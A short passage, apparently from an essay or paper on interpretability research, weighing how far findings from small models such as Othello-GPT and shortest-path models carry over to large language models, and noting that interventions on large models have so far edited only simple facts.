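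A positive result in a small model proves that something is possible, but not that it is common in models trained on text. Beckmann and Queloz call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment for this reason.

Negative results transfer even less well to language models. A model trained only on shortest paths gains little from learning the whole map, but language models are trained on far more varied text.

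Interventions on large models avoid this problem, but so far they have tested simpler structures. Replacing "spider" with "ant", for example, changes one intermediate fact. None of the ten cases includes an edit to a full-size language model's record of a situation whose many parts change from sentence to sentence. Such an edit would be the closest equivalent of flipping a disc on the Othello board.
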